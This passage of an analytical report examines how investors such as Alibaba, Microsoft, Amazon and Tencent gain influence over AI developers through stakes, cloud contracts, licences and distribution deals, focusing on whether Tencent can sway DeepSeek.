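The July valuation seems to include the new money, because the German article *Moonshot-Aktie in Sicht* (2026) gives about $31.5 billion for the same round. Alibaba took part in the round around the end of 2025, so its stake could be higher than 24 percent. Tencent's first investment and any other rounds missing from the table would lower it. At $35 billion, a 24 percent stake would be worth $8.4 billion, more than ten times what Alibaba originally paid. Alibaba therefore had a strong financial reason to let its rivals invest, whether or not it could have kept them out.

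Under Chinese company law, 36 percent of the votes would have been enough to block major changes. But Moonshot then had an offshore corporate structure, so foreign law and a private shareholders' agreement probably mattered more. Moonshot had to move its legal home to mainland China before filing for a Hong Kong listing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. By then, later investors had probably diluted Alibaba's stake to less than a third.

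Moonshot's reliance on Alibaba's computers has lasted longer. According to a July 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters, Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, and these chips provided a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Alibaba also reportedly expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud.

This kind of expectation is weaker than an exclusive contract, and there is no report that Moonshot signed one. In September 2026 it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds in return for a share of the revenue. These deals would give Moonshot more ways to reach customers and ease the strain that demand for K3 had put on its computing capacity. They might not help it train its next model, which would still require a large cluster of scarce chips. Moonshot has been free to choose its investors and publish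 its models, but it would find Alibaba hard to replace as a supplier.

### What Microsoft's early contracts with OpenAI covered

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had reportedly put in $13.75 billion by October 2024. The early terms appear in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator.

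Microsoft had little formal power on OpenAI's board. For a time it held an observer's seat, which normally lets the holder attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. One person also served on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership when their report came out in January 2025, so it is unclear what voting rights Microsoft had.

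The contracts were far more specific. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. When they extended the deal in 2023, Microsoft announced that its Azure cloud would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models). OpenAI therefore depended on one supplier for both training and sales, and could not simply rent more processors from Amazon if Microsoft ran short.

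OpenAI also benefited from this arrangement. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. But moving to Azure was slow. A change to OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still transferring its software in December 2020, 17 months after the partnership began. Moving again to another cloud could have taken a similar effort, even with no contract preventing it.

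Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation," and that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to do so. These rights came from a licence, which a company could hold without owning any shares. A stake alone, even one with 49 percent of the votes, would not have allowed Microsoft to copy OpenAI's models.

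### How OpenAI loosened the terms

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) put its resulting stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole of OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. The two companies revised the terms again on 27 April 2026 and announced the changes in matching statements (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

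| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purchases of computing | Exclusive to Azure at first; Microsoft later had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Sales through other clouds | Azure has exclusive rights to the API | API exclusivity continues until AGI, except for US national security customers; non-API products may run on any cloud | OpenAI may sell every product on any cloud, but normally launches on Azure first |
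| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI, with rights lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Continue until an expert panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a fixed total |

Under its right of first refusal, Microsoft had to be offered any new computing contract before OpenAI could turn to another supplier. Once Microsoft no longer had this right, OpenAI could choose other suppliers more easily, though it had also promised to spend a very large sum with Microsoft. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

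Microsoft's statement also lists a new provision in 2025 that OpenAI "is now able to" release open-weight models if they meet certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contract restricted their release in some way. It is the clearest sign in either case that a contract with an investor affected a developer's release policy. The statement does not define the criteria or specify who decides whether a model meets them.

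By early 2026 the remaining limits on sales were holding OpenAI back. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Many large companies already run their software on Amazon's or Google's cloud and may prefer to buy AI models there.

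OpenAI had already found another investor with a cloud business, Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. OpenAI therefore reduced its reliance on Microsoft partly by making large commitments to Amazon, one of them exclusive. It depends less on any single supplier than it did in 2019, but it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with the two companies.

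The April agreement removed Microsoft's exclusive rights without requiring it to give up any of its large stake. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud, including the API products that had been exclusive to Azure for most customers. This is good evidence that the contract had been the main obstacle to selling on other clouds. The stake may have made Microsoft more willing to relax the terms, since it gains as a shareholder when OpenAI sells more through Amazon or Google.

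### The terms that FTC staff found

The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. FTC staff used legal orders to obtain internal documents. But the report omits many names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership contained a particular term. The staff also cautioned that the report is not a formal legal or economic analysis.

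Amazon and Google are a closer match for Tencent's eventual position at DeepSeek, because they reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. By the time of the report, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. Press reports said Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which was more than Google had invested. One cloud company argued in an internal document that it risked little by building servers for its partner, since it could use them itself or rent them to others if the partner ran out of money.

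At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the investor's cloud. Any delay in preparing the model for the cloud would therefore hold up the developer's release too. The developer also could not keep a substantially better version for its own service. Such terms limit when and how a company can release its work, and an investor can enforce them without voting rights.

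Other terms gave investors information and a chance to influence decisions:

- At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends.
- At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
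- At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, and one respondent described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

A shareholder in a Chinese company can ask to inspect its account books, but that right does not cover its engineers' unpublished methods. The cloud companies learned such methods through agreements to share technology and staff. Several terms of those agreements would have been useful to Tencent, which was trying to improve its own models.

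The developers benefited too, receiving technical support, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts, some of them much larger than certain advertised ones. FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices, so it is difficult to judge how much of the benefit depended on the investment.

Technical barriers can keep a developer with its investor after their contract ends. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through that company's cloud, and much of the software written for one chip does not work on another. A developer that has adapted its models to Amazon's chips would have to rewrite part of its software to leave Amazon's cloud.

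### How far the comparison with Tencent's proposal goes

Tencent's proposed 20 percent stake was smaller than Alibaba's in Moonshot or Microsoft's in OpenAI. Moonshot's history suggests that a company can work with a shareholder's rivals and release open models even when that shareholder has a larger stake than Tencent proposed. But Moonshot's voting arrangements are not public, so it is unclear whether Alibaba was unable to interfere or chose not to. A stronger reason to think Tencent could not have controlled DeepSeek is that Liang would have kept about 80 percent of his own votes.

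None of the April reports mentioned a cloud contract, exclusive sales rights or a licence to unpublished research, and this is the larger gap in the evidence. A 5 percent stake with terms like those Microsoft obtained in 2019 could have left DeepSeek more dependent on Tencent than a 20 percent stake without them.

Some of Microsoft's terms would have been hard to apply to DeepSeek. An exclusive licence has little value for a model that anyone may already download and run, such as R1. To give Tencent something comparable, DeepSeek would have had to stop publishing new models or at least delay their release. Liang had said that open publication helped DeepSeek attract researchers, so he would have had a strong reason to refuse.

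DeepSeek also needed an investor's servers less urgently than Moonshot or OpenAI did. Its parent, High-Flyer, had built a large cluster before the export controls, and by June 2026 DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre of its own. Moonshot still got a key part of its computing power from Alibaba two years after the investment, and OpenAI had no large alternative to Azure in its early years with Microsoft.

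Liang's wealth set DeepSeek apart even more. He supplied 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan it raised in June, or about 39 percent. Tencent supplied 10 billion yuan, about 20 percent of the round, whereas Alibaba had supplied 80 percent of Moonshot's round in February 2024. Without Tencent, DeepSeek could still have raised about 41 billion yuan.

Few AI developers have a founder who can help fund the company himself. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for the developers they studied, so those developers had few alternatives if they disliked an investor's terms. Liang could turn down a demand for votes or exclusivity and cover part of the shortfall himself. His money was less useful for getting advanced chips, because American export controls limited what DeepSeek could buy at any price.

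## How Tencent could influence DeepSeek without votes

After two rounds Tencent owns about 4 percent of DeepSeek, through partnerships whose votes Liang casts. It could still influence the company in other ways, much as cloud companies in the United States gained a say over their partners' releases through contracts. The worry about Tencent rests on three premises:

1. Investing gives Tencent ways to put pressure on DeepSeek that it would otherwise lack.
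2. Tencent's interests differ from DeepSeek's on research, prices or open releases.
3. The pressure is strong enough to change Liang's decisions, and Tencent would think it worth using.

If all three are true, DeepSeek will at some point do something for Tencent's benefit that it would not otherwise have done. A means and a motive are not enough, because Liang could refuse.

### Where their interests differ

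Tencent and DeepSeek differ most clearly over research. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent is more commercial. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November that it would keep checking whether its AI investments led to useful products, and that it expected usage to turn into revenue and eventually profit, according to *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (TechNode, 2026). If DeepSeek had to choose between spending a year on a new training method or on a shopping agent for WeChat, Tencent would probably prefer the agent.

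Tencent benefits from low DeepSeek prices because it uses the models, but higher prices would make its own competing models easier to sell. Its stake is too small to give it much more reason to want higher prices. If DeepSeek raised its prices and earned an extra 100 million yuan in profit, Tencent's share would be about 4 million, and it would lose money overall if its own bill for DeepSeek's models rose by more than that. There is little sign that Tencent wants higher prices in general. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*, counts Tencent among the companies that price aggressively and put market share ahead of profit.

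Open releases let Tencent run DeepSeek's models on its own servers, and Tencent publishes the weights of some of its own models too. But an open release also gives Alibaba and ByteDance the same model on the same day. Tencent would benefit more if its competitors got new models later or not at all.

Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek's competitors. *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026) describes a Tencent portfolio that includes model makers such as Moonshot and chip designers such as Enflame. A cheap and capable DeepSeek model raises the value of one Tencent investment and may lower that of others. The second premise is therefore plausible for research priorities and early access to models, but weaker for prices.

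### Computing power

A company that rents processors to an AI developer can pressure it by raising the price or declining to renew the contract. This pressure is strongest when processors are scarce, as they were in 2026. On an earnings call in August, Lau said Tencent could resell some of the computing it had ordered at a price at least 30 percent higher than it had agreed to pay a few months earlier. According to Now Finance's *700丨劉熾平:AI可讓微信變得更智能 有望轉化為巨大價值*, he also expected considerable revenue from renting out computing through Tencent's cloud.

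It is unclear whether DeepSeek rents any of that computing. The reports on the two funding rounds do not mention such a contract, so this kind of influence is conjecture. But DeepSeek limited use of its chat service in November, citing capacity constraints, according to a TechNode headline. A supplier with spare processors would have had some bargaining power then.

DeepSeek's own data centre should reduce its need to rent computing power. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips at the site, which it is building in Inner Mongolia. It has also published software, created with Huawei, for programming such chips. This would make DeepSeek less dependent on Tencent and other cloud companies but much more dependent on Huawei. Huawei is not among the named investors in either round, so DeepSeek may come to rely on a supplier that owns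 none of its shares, even though investors are the ones expected to create such reliance.

DeepSeek could also rent servers from other investors. China Mobile and China Telecom, which both run cloud businesses, joined the second round. If Tencent tried to use its servers to influence DeepSeek's research, it would risk losing the contract to one of them.

### Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and WeChat

The best-documented commercial ties are in distribution. Tencent's use of DeepSeek's models in Yuanbao sets it apart from other large Chinese internet companies, according to *Tencent Q1 revenue miss heightens pressure for AI payoff*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times from May. A newer tie involves WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office tasks, and CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding product. When DeepSeek (2026) released its V4.1-Flash model in September, it named WorkBuddy, including CodeBuddy, as one of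 two "official partners" that already supported the model.

Nobody has published the terms of that partnership. The other official partner was OpenCode, a coding agent that does not belong to Tencent, so the status was not reserved for investors. Supporting a model on its release day usually takes preparation, so Tencent's developers may have seen V4.1-Flash early, but OpenCode's would have had the same advantage.

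WorkBuddy could give Tencent some influence. Lau described it as a coordinator that chooses among models according to the quality and cost of the result. Tencent's own Hunyuan (Hy) models are among the options, and he said they could become the main choice if they performed best, Now Finance reported. Tencent writes the rules for this choice. For example, if WorkBuddy sent half of its tasks to DeepSeek and Tencent wanted DeepSeek to add a feature for office users, Tencent could offer to raise that share to 70 percent or threaten to cut it to 20 percent.

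How much that would hurt DeepSeek depends on who runs the model. If WorkBuddy calls DeepSeek's paid service, DeepSeek loses revenue when the tasks go elsewhere. If Tencent runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, it need not pay DeepSeek anything, so DeepSeek would lose no revenue. DeepSeek's revenue is also tiny next to its funding. AI Central's blog post *The Dark Horse Goes Public* puts it at 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Even if all of that had come from Tencent, it would equal only about 0.3 percent of the roughly 156 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its two rounds.

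Yuanbao has become a weaker source of influence. By June it had more than 100 million monthly users, compared with more than 340 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat*. In November Lau said that Tencent had substantially cut spending on Yuanbao because the app had not met its expectations. Tencent is now prioritizing improvements to the app over winning new users.

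WeChat matters more in the long run. Together with its international version, it had about 1.43 billion monthly accounts in Tencent's first-quarter results. Tencent is developing an assistant called Xiaowei inside WeChat, which was in limited testing by August. The model behind it could reach far more people than DeepSeek's own app. Reports on Xiaowei do not mention a role for DeepSeek, so the idea that Liang would change his plans to win a place in WeChat is a guess. It is less plausible because he has said he is interested only in better models.

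Tencent has needed DeepSeek as well. In May, Nomura's analysts called the partnership an "important fallback option" in case Tencent's own models failed to reach the top tier. Hy3, Tencent's model at the time, trailed DeepSeek's in coding and in handling nuances of language. Tencent would therefore be reluctant to start a dispute with DeepSeek, although a better Hunyuan model would make it easier to do without the partnership.

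### Financial information

DeepSeek's investors reportedly receive financial information that can help them in other negotiations, though it does not by itself let them force the company to do anything. AI Central reported that DeepSeek keeps more than half of its revenue from selling access to V4 as gross profit, after the direct cost of providing the service. An investor that was also a customer and saw this in the accounts would know that DeepSeek could afford a large discount.

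Frequent reporting to investors can also change what managers pay attention to. The Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech published an account of an investor who demanded daily user figures from another AI company. Managers who have to explain every dip in daily users have a reason to move engineers from research to the app. The account is weak evidence about Tencent and DeepSeek, because its source is anonymous and it concerns a different company. DeepSeek reportedly gave second-round investors little material, which suggests it would resist a similar demand.

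Tencent's advantage should also shrink once DeepSeek files for a stock market listing, because DeepSeek would have to publish its accounts. Alibaba and every other competitor could then read much of what Tencent now learns privately. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* reported in July that DeepSeek was working with accounting firms to finish its financial report by the end of December.

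### Hopes of further money

A company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its current investors happy. DeepSeek went back to Tencent within months of the first round and received another 10 billion yuan. Tencent could have refused to invest again, or invested only in return for some concession, but no source reports that it asked for one.

DeepSeek could also have easily managed without Tencent in the second round. If Tencent had stayed out and nobody had replaced it, the round would still have raised about 95 billion yuan, nearly twice DeepSeek's original target.

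CATL invested as much as Tencent. According to Yicai Global, China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money in the second-round partnership and Monolith 7.2 percent, not far below Tencent's 9.6 percent. The other investors included Meituan, NetEase, the phone maker Vivo, the carmaker Geely and the social network Xiaohongshu. They want different things from DeepSeek. A phone maker might like small models that run on its devices, while a telecoms company might prefer to sell DeepSeek computing. The investors would struggle to agree on a demand, and Liang could replace any one of them.

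This could change if investors lose interest in AI. DeepSeek has committed to a very expensive data centre, and if it then ran short of cash, Tencent could ask for much more. Tencent had 533.7 billion yuan in cash at the end of March, so it would probably still have money to invest.

### Pressure for a stock market listing

DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai in 2027. Liang had reportedly ruled out any listing, and reports of the plan appeared only after outsiders had invested. In September DeepSeek hired Citic Securities to prepare a possible listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, according to Reuters in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. An entity under Citic Securities then invested in the second round. Banks earn fees for arranging listings, so Citic had a more direct interest in the listing than Tencent did.

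None of these reports says that Tencent pushed for the listing. Investors often want a listing so that they can sell their shares, but Tencent promised to keep its first-round stake for five years and could gain little from a quick exit. A listing would put a market price on its stake, but Tencent still could not sell the locked-up part.

DeepSeek has its own reasons for listing. Mint's *China’s DeepSeek Prepares to List Shares in Shanghai Next Year* cites people familiar with the plan as saying the listing would fund costly research and growth. AI Central wrote that Liang had told investors he needed to offer the kind of pay a listed company can in order to keep his team together. This fits the earlier reports about employees' stock options.

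A listing could still affect DeepSeek's research more than Tencent's stake does. Listed companies publish regular results, and their share prices can fall sharply after a bad quarter, which also makes employees' shares worth less. If Liang spent two years on a training method that failed, thousands of shareholders would see the cost. The STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies. It also allows some shares to carry extra votes, so Liang could probably keep control, though he could not stop the share price from falling.

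In February 2025, before Tencent's investment, executives at DeepSeek and High-Flyer were already discussing whether to shift from research to earning revenue and eventually profit, according to The Information's report in CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds*. A later move towards commercial products would therefore not by itself be good evidence of Tencent's influence.

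### How outside money can make DeepSeek more independent

In early 2026, DeepSeek relied on Liang and his hedge fund for money, was losing well-known researchers, and had too little computing power for its plans. Without new money, it might have had to rent more processors from Tencent or Alibaba, and it would have been a less important customer with a weaker position in any dispute. The argument against investment depends on the assumption that, despite these problems, DeepSeek could get everything it needed without outside investors.

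The two funding rounds let DeepSeek build its own data centres. A developer that owns its data centre can train a model without asking a cloud company for capacity or showing it how much computing each project uses. The rounds raised about $23 billion, still far less than the more than $100 billion that its American competitors Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Tencent supplied only about 13 percent of the $23 billion, so most of the money behind DeepSeek's greater independence came from others.

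Keeping staff also matters for DeepSeek's independence, because if the people who know how to train its models leave for Tencent, Tencent gains much of their knowledge without needing any influence over the company. The funding rounds gave employees' shares a price set by outsiders, and the investors promised not to recruit from DeepSeek. AI Central reported in September that DeepSeek had lost important contributors to ByteDance, Xiaomi and Tencent "in recent months". It gave no names or dates for the departures to Tencent, so they may have happened before the promise took effect. A departure to Tencent after June would be a reason to doubt that the promise works.

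On balance, the outside money seems to have helped DeepSeek. The strongest argument for it is that DeepSeek can depend less on cloud companies, because it now has the means to build a data centre it would otherwise have had to rent. Liang also still casts nearly all of DeepSeek's votes, since the state AI fund was the only new investor to get any and its stake is small. The case is weaker for DeepSeek's freedom to set research policy, because a data centre of this size is expensive to run and someone will eventually expect revenue from it.

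### What DeepSeek has done since the June round

Bloomberg's Fan and Li reported that Liang pledged, in at least one meeting with prospective investors, to keep developing open models while pursuing AGI, and that DeepSeek's senior managers told prospective investors that ground-breaking research would come before short-term commercial results. These accounts come from unnamed people, and there is no report that the pledges are in a contract. Even so, an investor who heard them and invested anyway has little ground to complain when DeepSeek gives away its next model.

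A purported transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors spread online in July, though Bloomberg had not verified it. Yicai reported that it showed Liang discussing DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States in AI. Days later, DeepSeek told some of the prospective investors in its second round that they would not sign agreements as planned. People familiar with the matter said DeepSeek paused partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports.

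DeepSeek later resumed the talks and completed the round. The pause is modest evidence that Liang was not afraid of upsetting investors, since he was prepared to delay raising billions of yuan over a leak. The evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek had been short of money, but it had just closed the first round.

DeepSeek's releases are a better test of Tencent's influence. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash on 10 September with a technical report and open weights. The model is cheap to run because it uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters at a time to read text and 16 billion to write it. The MIT licence lets anyone use it commercially, as Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat, so Tencent's competitors got it on the same terms as Tencent.

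DeepSeek also cut its prices by up to 32 percent. Outside peak hours, a million tokens cost $0.003 if the model has recently read and stored the same text, $0.15 if the text is new to it, and $0.60 for output. Suppose that a coding agent rereads 10 million stored tokens, reads 1 million new ones and writes 500,000:

cost = (10 × $0.003) + (1 × $0.15) + (0.5 × $0.60) = $0.48

The same job costs $0.96 at peak times. DeepSeek also began phasing out its larger V4-Pro model and redirected V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash at the lower price until a new Pro version was ready.

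The release hurt at least one other company that Tencent had backed. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 8 percent at one point that day, according to Lianhe Zaobao. V4.1-Flash also beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on some tests at a much lower price. If Tencent was trying to protect its other AI investments, it failed in this case. But Tencent also uses AI models and gains when they are cheap, so the price cut does not prove that DeepSeek ignored its wishes. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek carried on as before, since it had started a price war with V2 in 2024, two years before Tencent invested.

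### What would count as evidence of Tencent's influence

A change at DeepSeek would be good evidence of Tencent's influence if it helped Tencent in particular and DeepSeek had little other reason to make it. The table compares some possible changes with what was known by early December 2026.

| Possible change | What is known |
|---|---|
| Tencent's products get a new model well before its open release | No report of this. WorkBuddy supported V4.1-Flash on release day, but so did OpenCode |
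| A new licence shuts out Tencent's competitors | V4.1-Flash has an MIT licence, which does not |
| Tencent pays less than other large customers | Unknown, because such discounts are usually private |
| DeepSeek moves its computing to Tencent's cloud despite cheaper offers | No report of this. DeepSeek is building its own data centre |
| DeepSeek chooses chips from a company Tencent has backed | The planned data centre uses Huawei's chips |
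| Researchers leave model training to build features for WeChat | No report of this |

Some of these changes could have innocent explanations. DeepSeek might delay an open release because it needed more time for safety tests, or move researchers to an agent for WeChat because Liang thought the work would improve the model. The case for influence would be much stronger if several changes happened at around the same time, or if people inside DeepSeek described a request from Tencent that Liang had initially opposed.

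None of the reports on DeepSeek since June describes such a request. This is some evidence that none was made, because the company attracts close attention and its licences and standard prices are public. It is weaker evidence about private matters such as discounts, cloud contracts and research plans, and Tencent had been an investor for only about six months. DeepSeek's planned listing may settle some of these points, since a prospectus in China normally discloses a company's largest customers and suppliers. If Tencent is among them, investors will be able to see roughly how much DeepSeek sells to it or buys from it.
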